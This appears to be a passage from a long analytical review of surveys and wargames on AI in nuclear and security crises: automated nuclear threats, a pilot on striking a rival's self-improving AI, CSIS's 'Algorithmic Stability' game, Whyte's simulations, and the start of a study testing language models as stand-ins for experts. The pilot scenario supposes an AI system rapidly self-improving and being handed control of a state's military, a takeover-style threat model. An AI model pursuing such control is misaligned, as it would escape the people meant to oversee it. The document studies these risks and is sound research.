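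Explicit nuclear threats also worked against the coercing state by making the first group of citizens more inclined to see Russia as a danger, more willing to raise military spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automated threats didn't produce measurably stronger reactions than ordinary explicit threats, but Schwartz and Horowitz point out that many answers were already close to the end of the scale.

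Leaders also have strong reasons to keep control themselves. Horowitz argues that they generally avoid limiting their own options over escalation, that armed forces want full control of their most destructive weapons, and that militaries increasingly understand how algorithms fail. An early-warning algorithm, for example, would have to learn from simulated attacks because there are almost no real ones. A state confident in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, has little need for automation, but one that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first few minutes may be tempted. Horowitz concedes that there is hardly any evidence yet on how states will integrate AI into nuclear systems.

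China, France, Britain and the United States have made policy commitments to limit AI in nuclear decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz do not list Russia, the coercing state in the experiment, among them.

A rival would also have reason to doubt that a launch was really automated, because a government that wanted the benefits of automation without its dangers would announce the system and secretly keep a way to cancel the launch. The respondents did not face this doubt because, in the scenario, allied intelligence had confirmed that the machine was running. Real governments may know little about what a rival's AI can do, a problem that players face over several rounds in the game behind CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. The 12-point gain in credibility is therefore best read as the most that automation could achieve with the public, under conditions that a coercing state would struggle to create.

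### Striking a rival's self-improving AI

Leaders might also consider attacking an AI system before it has harmed or threatened anyone. A researcher who studies how to reduce conflict in AI arms races tested this scenario in an online pilot with 42 people from the Telegram channel of an internet forum whose members often discuss AI risk. The participants were not officials or a representative sample of the public.

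About half of the respondents imagined being President of the United States. In the scenario, advisers report that a Chinese AI system has begun to improve itself rapidly, and that China intends to give it control of Chinese systems, including the military, within days or weeks. China seems to be hiding its position to delay a response. The advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike with all available capabilities, and don't expect any further reliable intelligence in time to help. When asked, 38% said they would authorise the strike.

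If 21 people read the scenario, that is eight of them, and the margin of error runs from about 21% to 59%. The pilot mainly tested whether imagining the crisis changed how likely people thought cooperation between the United States and China was over the next 100 years, so the other half of the participants saw no scenario. Those who read it gave somewhat higher probabilities for all four forms of cooperation in the survey. Their average for a mutual pause in AI development was 19%, compared with 13% in the other group.

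Nobody read a version of the crisis without AI or with different advice, so we can't tell from the 38% how much the AI contributed. The wording may have had a large effect. For example, the sentence about intelligence rules out new information, which removes an option that could be better than striking now. Suppose the president thinks there is a 40% chance that the threat is real, that ignoring a real threat would do 100 units of harm, and that a strike would do 30 units whether or not the threat is real. Striking now does 30 units of harm, and doing nothing has an expected harm of 40. If the president could wait for reliable intelligence and still strike in time, the expected harm would be only 12, because the strike would happen only if the threat was real.

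Unanimous advice has a similar effect. A respondent who knows little about Chinese AI has good reason to defer when every expert in the scenario agrees and none suggests an alternative. Real advisers would probably disagree with one another. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, national security practitioners were divided on whether a loss of control over AI would be visible before it mattered. In Lin-Greenberg's crewed-aircraft games, where players knew exactly what had happened, one officer kept resisting an immediate strike until his teammates overruled him.

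The answer format also pushes respondents towards force. Lin-Greenberg's teams could invent their own responses, and the drone teams came up with measures between a strike and doing nothing. The president in the AI scenario can only say yes or no, and cannot threaten, negotiate, sabotage the data centre or call Beijing. Respondents who preferred one of these options may have said yes to avoid doing nothing, or no to avoid a war.

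On the other hand, the scenario may have lowered support by describing a strike "using all available capabilities", which is frightening to authorise. Some respondents who refused it might have accepted a limited attack on one facility. People who follow debates about AI risk may find a self-improving system more plausible than most voters would, but they may also have thought harder about how a war between nuclear powers would end.

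A proper test would randomly vary the advice (unanimous or divided), the prospect of further intelligence, and the nature of the breakthrough (an AI or a new missile defence). It would need about 170 people per version to reliably detect a 15-point difference between two versions. It should also tell respondents how China might respond. The scenario never mentions that China has nuclear weapons, so a respondent could order the strike without considering the retaliation that Schwartz and Horowitz asked British MPs to weigh.

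## A wargame on not knowing a rival's AI

The president in the online pilot received alarming intelligence about China's AI, and the experts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's survey knew that a rival's AI weapon had killed American troops. Governments will often know much less. In early 2023 the Futures Lab at CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran a wargame to test whether it matters how much leaders know about a rival's AI. On most measures, players behaved alike regardless of how much they knew. But once the fighting had spread, those who knew less retaliated more forcefully. Only 29 people played, too few to settle either result.

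### Green State, Purple State and a script

All 29 players had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played the government of Green State, which has a treaty to defend Orange State, a small country in a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both have a nuclear second-strike capability. CSIS invented the countries so that players would bring fewer of their opinions about real powers into the game.

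The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups, each in its own room with a facilitator. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the same military balance and the same goal of deterring Purple from attacking Orange while limiting the risk of a wider war. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, and that the two sides were about equal. The other group knew that Purple used AI but not how much or for what.

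CSIS had fixed Purple's moves in advance without telling the players, so Purple escalated in every round whatever Green did. This makes the two groups easier to compare, because players' early choices don't change the problems they face later.

In the first round, each player chose three responses to the dispute from a menu of 24, with six options each for diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses. CSIS graded each option from 1 (low) to 6 (high) by how much it would escalate the crisis.

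Purple then fired about 40 cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base. Half got through, killing up to 20 Orange personnel and four Green military advisers. Players chose a military response and named the part of Purple's "battle network", the system armed forces use to find and hit targets, that they wanted to attack. CSIS divided the network into five layers: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making and weapons.

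In the third round, Purple struck targets across Orange and Green, including Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber airfields. Green lost a tenth of its air and naval forces. Purple warned that further Green strikes might force it to use nuclear weapons, and the players chose again.

Players also rated, from 1 to 6, the risk that their response would lead to nuclear escalation. A 1 meant no risk, 2 a risk of limited conventional fighting, 3 a risk of conventional strikes on nuclear forces, 4 a limited nuclear attack, 5 a large nuclear attack on nuclear forces, and 6 a large nuclear attack on civilians. The question was about how likely escalation was, but these grades describe how severe it would be. A player who saw a 60% chance of conventional retaliation and a 2% chance of a limited nuclear attack could reasonably have answered 2 or 4.

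### Similar choices until the last round

| Measure | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of response, round 1 | Usually a mix | Usually a mix | No |
| Average force of responses, round 1 | Similar | Similar | No |
| Layer to attack, rounds 2 and 3 | Decision-making | Weapons | No |
| Nuclear risk, round 2 | Limited conventional retaliation | Limited conventional retaliation | No |
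| Nuclear risk, round 3 | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | No |
| Military response, round 3 | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes, without nuclear weapons | Yes |

In the first round, the two groups chose options of similar average force but distributed them differently. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest level 10 times, compared with 4 times in the other group. Level 3 options made up 36% of the informed group's choices (14) and 60% of the other group's (23). CSIS interprets this to mean that players who knew what Purple's AI could do expected it to detect faint signals, such as quiet diplomacy or extra surveillance, while players who didn't know sent stronger signals to test Purple's capabilities and resolve.

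These counts fit about 13 players in each room making three choices each. If all 77 choices had been independent, a gap as wide as 36% versus 60% would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But the choices came from about 26 people who had been talking to one another, and level 3 is only one of six levels at which a gap could have appeared. If the two averages were equal, the players who knew about Purple's AI must also have balanced their mild choices with some at level 4 or higher, so they were not simply more cautious.

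### Why players who knew less used more force

The group that later struck harder began by emphasizing diplomacy more than the other group did, because its members wanted to reduce their uncertainty about Purple's AI. They suggested mediation by a third country and moving ships and aircraft away from Purple to show that they wanted to ease tensions. They also deployed more surveillance to find out how Purple used AI, although some feared that Purple would respond by deploying forces of its own.

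Players who knew about Purple's AI talked mostly about Purple's human leaders and how to get a clear message to them, but they also worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance for preparation for an attack. CSIS considers this unlikely because wars are rare and surveillance is common, so software trained on past events would be more likely to classify activity as surveillance. That reasoning would not hold if engineers trained a warning system on simulated attacks, as Horowitz expects they would have to, because the engineers would then decide how common attacks are in the training data.

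The groups also chose targets for different reasons. Players who knew about Purple's AI thought they could slow the crisis by attacking the decision-making layer, for instance by feeding false data to the software that advises Purple's leaders. They were wary of hitting data centres, which often share sites with power and telecommunications equipment that civilians need. Players who knew little about the AI preferred to destroy weapons, because this would reduce Purple's ability to retaliate however it made decisions. Some also argued against cutting Purple's communications, because algorithms without new information would give its leaders even worse advice.

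By the third round, everyone agreed that Purple was hostile and that further escalation was imminent. Players who knew about the AI chose limited strikes to signal to both Purple's leaders and its algorithms that a way out remained. The other group argued for "escalating to de-escalate", meaning a blow heavy enough to persuade Purple to stop. CSIS interprets this as using conventional force to make up for missing intelligence.

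Uncertainty could lead a sensible player to this conclusion. Suppose a limited strike ends the war 60% of the time, but only if Purple recognises it as restraint. A heavy strike ends the war 40% of the time either way, because it destroys weapons that Purple needs. A player who is sure that Purple will recognise restraint should choose the limited strike. A player who thinks Purple has a 50% chance of recognising it expects the limited strike to work 30% of the time, and should choose the heavy one. The two options are equally good when the chance of recognition is two-thirds.

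The model leaves out Purple's nuclear threat. Suppose a nuclear attack is ten times as bad as ending the war is good. The heavy strike then loses its advantage for the uncertain player if it raises the risk of a nuclear attack by more than 1 percentage point. Players in the uncertain group chose more force without rating the nuclear risk significantly higher. They may have thought that a heavier conventional strike was no more dangerous, or the rating scale may have been too crude to register a small increase in the risk.

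*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a much larger game, with 580 players in 115 teams, in which uncertainty made players more cautious. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial crisis with an equally strong rival. The researchers varied whether the team had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command system, and whether the rival had one that could disable the team's. In the more intense of two scenarios, only teams with the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons: 21% of those whose own system was safe and 11% of those whose system was vulnerable. Among players whose teams were vulnerable and had no cyber weapon, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use.

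Schneider and colleagues conclude that misplaced confidence was more dangerous than fear. The descriptions of the cyber weapon and the vulnerability used almost the same hedged language, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, about 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway.

Players in the cyber game doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work, which is a reason not to start a nuclear war. The CSIS players instead doubted that Purple would understand a restrained response, so they had less reason to choose one. But some vulnerable teams in the cyber game protected their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower commanders or to an automatic system, which makes an accidental launch more likely.

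### What 29 players can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of n people, the smallest difference that a study can detect to this standard is about

d = 2.8 × √(2/n),

where d is measured in standard deviations, a standard deviation being roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from the average. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% standard, and 0.84, which comes from the 80%. The formula rearranges one given by Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*.

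With 14 or 15 players per group, CSIS could reliably detect only differences larger than about one standard deviation. If players' answers on the six-point risk scale had a standard deviation of one point, the groups' averages would have had to differ by about a full step, such as from conventional strikes on nuclear forces to a limited nuclear attack, for CSIS to detect the difference reliably. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 people per group, and detecting a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 393.

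If knowledge of Purple's AI had shifted players' answers by half a standard deviation, a game of this size would have found a significant difference only about one time in four. Even if the two groups' averages had been identical, the margin of error would have been about three-quarters of a standard deviation in each direction. The null results therefore make very large effects on strategy, targeting and perceived risk unlikely, but they cannot rule out moderate ones.

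Low statistical power is common in quantitative political science. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, collected more than 16,000 tests from about 2,000 articles and found the median analysis had about 10% power. CSIS did at least put its null results first. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, find that fewer than 2% of political science articles that use statistics report only null findings in their abstracts.

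### Two rooms instead of 29 people

The power calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the players answered independently. The players in each room discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive retired general could have changed a dozen answers. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people in a group and r is the correlation between their answers. With 14 or 15 people in a room and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is about 2.35, so the 29 players are equivalent to about 12 independent ones. The smallest detectable difference rises to about 1.6 standard deviations.

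Ignoring the grouping also produces false positives. With the same correlation of 0.1, a test that treats the players as independent will find a "significant" difference between the two rooms about one time in five when the intelligence about Purple's AI had no effect. Brown, Hedeker and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment*, warn that this happens even when researchers assign people to conditions individually, as CSIS did, but then run the experiment in groups.

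Researchers cannot use the design effect formula to correct a comparison of one room with another, because they need several rooms in the same condition to learn how much rooms differ anyway. *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design* (Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to a Thai trial of a depression treatment that compared one hospital with another. Any difference could have come from the treatment or from the hospitals. Likewise, the stronger response in the third round of the CSIS game could have come from what the players did not know or from who was in the room.

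If one room was always going to be more forceful than the other, it had a 1 in 2 chance of being assigned the "unknown" condition. CSIS describes two exercises but doesn't specify whether each had both conditions. If each did, there were four rooms, and the two "unknown" rooms would be the two most forceful by chance 1 time in 6. The equivalent figure for Lin-Greenberg's drone game was 1 in 35.

*Randomised and non-randomised studies*, a guide to trials of public health measures, sets a minimum of four groups per condition, because no result can reach the 5% standard with fewer. CSIS could have met this minimum by dividing its players into eight teams of three or four. There are 70 ways to assign eight teams to two conditions of four, so if all four "unknown" teams had been more forceful than all four others, that would have been fairly strong evidence. Any less clear-cut result would have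 missed the 5% standard.

### One significant result out of six

CSIS tested at least six outcomes and found a significant difference in one. If knowledge of Purple's AI affected nothing and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If talking in the same room raised each test's false alarm rate to one in five, the chance would be about 74%. The real figures are probably lower, because the outcomes overlap and a forceful group is probably forceful on several measures. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.8% for six tests. A result that would occur by chance 3% of the time would therefore pass the usual test but fail the corrected one.

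Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 14 or 15 people per group, a difference must be at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation to be significant. If the true effect of not knowing about Purple's AI was 0.3 standard deviations, any significant result would be at least 2.5 times too large.

The players' reasons are the best argument for taking the third-round result seriously, because they explain why uncertainty would lead to more force. But the reasons came from the same groups that made the choices, so if one person convinced the others that they had to escalate to de-escalate, that person's influence would show in both the votes and the explanations. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that much of the value of a game played only once or twice lies in how players reach their decisions. The CSIS game suggests a plausible way that uncertainty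 about a rival's AI could cause escalation, which other researchers can test.

### Does AI stabilise or destabilise?

Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, writing for CSIS, conclude that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. They present the null results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, and urge national security officials to "stop worrying about Skynet", the murderous AI of the Terminator films.

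The game couldn't test whether AI is escalatory, because both groups faced a rival with AI. If AI made both groups more aggressive by the same amount, comparing them would not reveal it. CSIS would have needed a third group whose rival had no AI. The authors propose adding conditions with no AI and with more AI.

Players who knew about Purple's AI knew that it was no better than their own, while the others could imagine that it was far ahead. The uninformed players' forceful response may therefore have come from fear of being the weaker side rather than from uncertainty itself. A group that knew Purple was ahead might have responded at least as forcefully.

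The script makes it harder to interpret the escalation. *Wargames as Data* (2023), discussing another game with a scripted opponent, notes that such games mute the consequences of players' actions. The CSIS game cannot show whether a heavy strike would have stopped Purple or started a nuclear war. Purple also attacked again after each response, which may have taught the players that restraint does not work.

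An earlier game by the same think tank suggests that the format encourages escalation. CSIS's *The Coming Storm* describes three simulations in March 2022, in which more than 60 players with similar experience responded to invented Russian attacks that spilled over from Ukraine into Poland. The simulations did not vary the rival's AI. After the first attack, American and NATO players rated the risk of their chosen response at 5.8 out of 10 on average and its benefit at 4.9. After the second, 54% chose an immediate large-scale mobilisation. The report says that "a degree of escalation is built into the game". This built-in escalation can explain why both groups in the 2023 game used more force as the war grew, but not why one group used more than the other.

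Jensen and colleagues concede that they had too few players, and that differences in age, gender or professional background could have affected the results. Random assignment tends to even out such differences in large groups, but it is less reliable in groups of 14. If 12 of the 28 players had been military officers, for example, the chance of one room getting at least 8 of them would have been about one in four. The researchers would also like to include more players from outside the United States and to compare experts with the general public, since experts are often wrong and may not notice change.

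They recommend that states collect more intelligence on rivals' AI and that the United States and China discuss, before a crisis over Taiwan, how automation affects escalation. If uncertainty makes leaders more forceful, such talks could help. But the cyber game suggests that learning about a rival reassures leaders only if what they learn is reassuring, because the teams most likely to use nuclear weapons were the ones that knew their rival had a weakness and believed they had none themselves. A state whose AI is weaker than its rival's might therefore be safer if the rival does not know it.

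A better game would have five conditions, in which the rival's AI is worse than the player's, equal to it, better, unknown or absent. Teams should play separately, each counting as one observation. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation between any two conditions would take about 16 or 17 teams per condition, or roughly 400 players in total in teams of five. Schneider and colleagues recruited more than that over two years. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls on governments, funders and think tanks to pay for experimental wargames on AI and nuclear risk on a larger scale.

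## When AI is put in charge: Whyte's crisis simulations with professionals

Christopher Whyte, who teaches homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University, has run crisis simulations that vary how much authority an AI has, whereas the two groups in the CSIS game faced the same rival AI and differed in how much they knew about it. In Whyte's simulations, professionals handle a crisis that involves no AI, an AI that assists people, or an AI that makes decisions itself. Most hesitated when the AI was in charge, but those who expected AI to replace their profession acted rashly.

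### From assistant to decision-maker

In two earlier experiments on AI in cyber conflict, reported in *Learning to trust Skynet*, Whyte (2023) found that people with technical expertise were better at judging how useful and credible information was. Expertise helped less when they thought a human was part of the process, and they were then willing to act on less information. If the mere presence of a human reassures people, removing the human should worry them. The later simulations test this by changing who decides.

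"Bolts from the blue", in the journal International Relations, reports two large simulations that Whyte ran with military and policy professionals. According to a summary by the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte works, participants with an AI in charge of several aspects of the crisis hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. Those who had AI only as a tactical aid behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis. The summary does not include sample sizes or the size of these effects.

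The three symptoms are also closely related. Someone who asks for more intelligence usually puts off a decision, so one cautious act can count as both a request and a hesitation. Simulations may also make requests too easy. Players who can get another report within a minute have little reason not to order it, whereas real officials may wait hours for a satellite to pass over the right place.

The result for AI as an aid differs from what Chivvis and Kavanagh saw in their workshop, where an AI assistant slowed the experts down because they wanted to know how it worked. Experts who gather to discuss AI may question it more than people busy with a crisis do. An aid may also slow a group without changing its final choice, and a study that records only choices would not show the delay.

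### An election under attack

For a second project, Whyte recruited almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia. According to the VCU Wilder School, the scenario involved a foreign government interfering in an election in the participants' own country. One group faced only human hackers, and another faced hackers who had some help from AI. The third group learned that a "strategic" AI program was orchestrating the whole attack.

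Participants who faced the strategic AI tended to doubt their training and hesitate, and they asked for more intelligence than the other two groups. Those groups generally responded as they had been trained to. The result resembles the one in "Bolts from the blue", but here the AI belongs to the attacker, so participants' doubts about whether their own software works cannot explain the hesitation.

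Whyte (2025) reports the study in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, published in the Journal of Homeland Security and Emergency Management. The abstract describes the participants as decision-makers from across the United States and does not mention Europeans, so the article may cover only the American part of the sample. If so, its estimates are less precise than they would be with all 700 participants. With all 700 in three equal groups, the study could reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between any two groups, so it would probably have detected a moderate effect of AI-assisted hackers.

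Participants may reasonably have inferred from the words "strategic AI" that the attack was larger and faster, and that a government able to build such a program was more capable than one that hired hackers. Their hesitation would then be a response to a stronger opponent rather than to AI making the decisions. Whyte could rule this out by giving every group the same facts about the attack, such as the number of fake accounts and the voters they reached.

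Two accounts of the effect of training can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The university reports that experience and education influenced how people responded to AI-assisted attacks but not how they responded to the strategic AI. According to the abstract, the restraining effects of AI depend on training. Suppose 60% of highly trained people and 40% of less trained people act promptly against AI-assisted hackers, while 30% of each group do so against the strategic AI. Training then makes no difference to how people respond to the strategic AI, but the strategic AI reduces prompt action by 30 percentage points among the highly trained and by 10 among the less trained.

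If the real results look like this, the best-trained people change their behaviour most when a machine takes over the attack. Their training concerned human opponents, so those who notice the mismatch have good reason to doubt its procedures, though the change could also be a failure of nerve.

### People who expect AI to replace them

Most of the professionals thought AI could boost human abilities. A small group believed it could eventually replace their profession, and human expertise in general. This group accepted risks, pressed ahead against the AI-based threat and made decisions that contradicted their training. According to Whyte's abstract, education also did much less to steer them towards prudent choices.

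Whyte connects this belief to a "Great Machine" theory of history, a counterpart to the discredited "Great Man" theory, which explained events by the actions of exceptional leaders. In Whyte's version, societies put misplaced faith in the power of a single invention. Radio waves, for example, inspired stories about death rays and real attempts to build them during the First World War and the years after it. No death ray ever worked, but shortly before the Second World War scientists used radio waves to build radar. Someone who holds such a belief about AI treats it as one overwhelming force and ignores what a particular system can and cannot do.

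This belief could lead to rashness in at least two ways. A person who thinks that machines will soon make the whole profession obsolete may see little point in protecting its procedures. Or the belief may remove the uncertainty that makes others pause, because someone who is sure what AI can do has no reason to ask for more intelligence. The second explanation fits the cyber wargame by Schneider and colleagues, in which overconfidence led to the riskiest behaviour. They also cite a "Rubicon" theory of war, in which overconfidence can turn a state that was holding back into an attacker.

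Researchers could tell the explanations apart by asking participants to predict the AI's next move and say how sure they are. If certainty causes the rashness, participants who believe in replacement should be more confident in their predictions than their colleagues, and the most confident should act fastest. If resignation causes it, they should be about as confident as their colleagues but care less about the consequences of a mistake.

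The evidence on the believers is thin because there were few of them. If they made up a tenth of the 700 participants, each version of the scenario had about 23. Suppose the strategic AI made everyone, believers included, more hesitant by 0.4 standard deviations. Comparing groups of 23 would miss that effect nearly three times in four, and the believers would seem not to have become more hesitant. The report that they broke with their training is harder to explain this way, but small groups can also produce exaggerated differences.

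Whyte did not randomly assign the belief that AI will replace people either. People who expect AI to replace them may be younger, less attached to their jobs or more inclined to take risks. If Whyte asked about replacement after the simulation, the scenario could have led some participants to expect it, because they had just seen an AI run a whole attack. Asking a few weeks beforehand would avoid this problem. To test whether the belief causes rashness, researchers could have a random half of participants read a persuasive account of AI replacing emergency managers, then run the simulation with everyone.

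Whyte concludes that raising awareness of AI is not enough to solve the problem. The aircraft study also suggests this, since people who knew a little about AI changed their answers on its advice more often than people who knew nothing. A short course that impresses officials with the power of AI might lead more of them to believe it can replace people.

### What a pause is worth

National security organisations train people to hesitate less when they are uncertain, so by their standards most of Whyte's participants did badly. Whether the participants were wrong to hesitate depends on how sure they were and how much harm the delay caused.

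Suppose an agency suspects a foreign government of interfering in an election. Publicly naming the right government is worth 10 and naming the wrong one is worth −20. The agency could wait a week for intelligence that settles the question, but by then many people will have voted and naming the culprit will be worth only 5. If the agency is 60% sure of its suspect, naming it now has an expected value of 6 − 8, or −2, and waiting has an expected value of 3. If the agency is 90% sure, naming it now is worth 7 and waiting is worth 4.5. The two choices are equal when the agency is 80% sure.

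An attack run by an AI could change this calculation either way. The agency may be less sure who is responsible, which favours waiting, but the attack may also move faster, which makes waiting more harmful. If a week's delay left only a tenth of the original benefit, the agency should act as soon as it is about 69% sure. If the extra intelligence cannot reduce the agency's uncertainty, waiting only loses a week. Whyte's participants asked for more intelligence, but the value of doing so depends on whether anyone could find out what the AI was doing.

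The best-known case of useful doubt is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when the Oko satellite system wrongly reported an American nuclear launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, writes that Petrov discounted the alert because the system was new and untested. It adds that he had only one alarm to weigh and had time to doubt it. The system's novelty helped to prevent a disaster, since an officer who had watched it work perfectly for ten years might have believed the alert.

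Petrov could safely do nothing because the attack was not real. When a real rival is deciding how far to go, it also draws conclusions from inaction. In the theory behind CSIS's game, states bargain through threats and commitments, and restraint is harder to encourage when each side knows less about the other's capabilities and resolve. If a government stays silent because its officials distrust their own judgement, its rival may conclude that it will not resist.

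The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated conflict over Taiwan, played once with a US National Security Council made up of people and once with one run by AI. The human council used diplomacy mainly to set red lines, while the AI council sought high-level talks to reduce tensions. China backed down against the human council and invaded against the more cautious AI council. Two games cannot show that caution caused the invasion, because China's moves might have differed for other reasons. But the result is what one would expect if a rival mistakes restraint for weakness.

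Officials can sometimes avoid this choice by sending a signal while delaying the irreversible step. An agency that is unsure who is behind an attack on an election can disclose the attack, warn voters and promise consequences once it identifies the culprit. In a simulation that offers only action or delay, this would be recorded as hesitation. A better simulation would record separately whether participants postponed force, whether they sent the rival any message, and how long they took.

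Hesitation may also be temporary. The CSIS players who knew little about their rival's AI began with diplomacy and surveillance, but by the third round they were retaliating more forcefully than the informed group. A simulation that ended after the first decision would have shown only their caution. Whyte's participants might also have become more forceful if the extra intelligence had not arrived and the attack had continued.

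### AI or novelty

Whyte expects people's hesitation when an AI is in command to last. If it came only from the novelty of the situation, and not from characteristics of AI that worry people, it should fade as such systems become familiar. "Bolts from the blue" attributes the hesitation to a combination of uncertainties about what the new tool can do, who commands it and who is morally responsible for what it does.

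Experience would reduce only one of these three uncertainties. Officials who use a system for a year learn how often it fails, which reduces their doubts about its capability. But they don't learn whether a colonel may overrule it, or who will face an inquiry if it kills the wrong people, because a government has to settle those questions with rules. This is a good reason to doubt that familiarity alone will be enough.

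The data support this less directly. In the election study, experience and education made no difference to how people responded to the strategic AI. But none of them had experience of an AI directing a campaign against an election, and such experience might still help.

Research on cyber weapons gives some support to the idea that novelty encourages caution. Schneider and colleagues define an emerging technology as one that armed forces may have adopted but have not yet used extensively in conflict, which describes both AI and cyber weapons. They cite case studies, experiments and wargames that find little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent, and theorists who think uncertainty about these operations may encourage restraint. If such uncertainty can encourage restraint without any AI, part of the caution in Whyte's simulations may be a general reaction to unfamiliar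 technology.

Whyte's design cannot separate the two because the AI in charge was also the least familiar thing in the simulation. A better experiment would vary them independently. Some participants would face an attack by an AI and others one by human hackers. Half of each group would learn that the attacker's methods were entirely new, and the other half that their agency had dealt with the same methods in ten earlier elections. The table shows invented results, as the share of participants who delay their response:

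| Explanation | New AI | Familiar AI | New human methods | Familiar human methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only novelty matters | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Only AI matters | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Each adds something | 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Only the combination matters | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An experiment that compares a new AI with familiar hackers finds 50% against 30% in every row, so it cannot distinguish between the explanations. The middle two columns can. With 175 people in each of the four groups, or 700 in total as in Whyte's study, researchers could reliably detect an average effect of AI or of novelty of about 0.21 standard deviations. If familiarity reduces hesitation more for AI than for humans, the same sample could reliably detect that difference only if it were at least about 0.42 standard deviations.

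Telling participants that an attack is familiar may not make it feel familiar. Researchers could instead train a random half of the participants on several AI-run attacks, spend the same time training the other half on human-run ones, and then test everyone against an AI. This would also test Whyte's claim about exposure. To test the role of responsibility when the AI belongs to the participants' own side, researchers could also tell a separately randomized half that a named official can switch it off and will answer for its mistakes. If clear responsibility reduced hesitation and training barely did, Whyte's explanation would be much stronger.

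Officials might also hesitate because putting an AI in charge takes the decision away from the people who normally make it. They might hesitate just as much if a foreign ally's headquarters or a fixed automatic rule made the decision instead. "Bolts from the blue" compared AI in charge with AI as an aid and with no AI, so the role of AI and the loss of control increased together. Adding a group in which an unfamiliar human command makes the decisions would show how much of the hesitation comes from losing control.

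The VCU Wilder School reports that Whyte will spend the 2026–27 academic year as a nonresident fellow of the US Air Force Academy's Institute for Future Conflict, where his next project will be a study of how armed forces absorbed radar and early jet engines. He argues that having a technology is not enough, because an organisation must also fit it into its doctrine, training and decision-making. Historical cases like these can show how long people took to get used to a new machine, but they cannot show what those people would have decided in the same crisis without it.

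## A US–China wargame, and whether language models can stand in for experts

Few researchers can recruit almost 700 professionals for one study, as Whyte did. If language models made the same choices as officials, researchers could simulate a crisis thousands of times without recruiting anyone. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a game about a US–China crisis. The study had 214 national security experts play in 48 teams, then used language models to simulate teams playing the same game. The simulated teams reacted to the crisis in broadly similar ways, but they differed from the experts on many individual decisions and hardly argued.

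### A misfire near Taiwan

Jacquelyn Schneider, who also led the cyber wargame, designed the game with Max Lamparth and Harold Trinkunas. Its sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024, according to their *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*. The players had worked in the armed forces, intelligence, government or universities.

The players acted as deputy cabinet officials advising the US president in an imagined 2026. The US has promised Taiwan new missiles, China has rehearsed an invasion, and small boats of China's maritime militia are crowding an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The militia has already fired light weapons at an American helicopter. The crews are overworked and their defences react too slowly, so the commander asks to switch on a new AI system that identifies threats and directs the whole group's weapons. It can fire on its own or leave the final decision to a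 person. According to the briefing, letting it fire on its own makes the group 25–30% more effective in combat. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

In the first move, the researchers randomly varied how often the system had judged threats correctly in tests (70–85% or 95–99% of the time) and how well the system and its crew were prepared. The crew had only basic training in one version, while in the other it was well trained and the system had also passed tests under stress. Teams then chose any number of orders from a list of seven, which ran from firing on nearby Chinese boats to holding fire at all costs. Three of the orders covered whether the new system would choose targets and fire, choose targets and leave the firing to people, or do neither.

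In the second move, the president let the system fire on its own regardless of what a team had recommended, and three days later a destroyer opened fire on the militia boats, causing many Chinese casualties. Some teams, chosen at random, then learned that China was claiming the seas around Taiwan and control of its airspace, and that President Xi Jinping had secretly said the time was ripe to take the island. The others learned that China had condemned the attack, called for calm and withdrawn its boats. Teams chose their responses from a list that included diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and invasion.

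### What the experts chose

The weapon's accuracy and its crew's training had no detectable effect on the experts' orders, but China's posture affected how the experts responded to the misfire.

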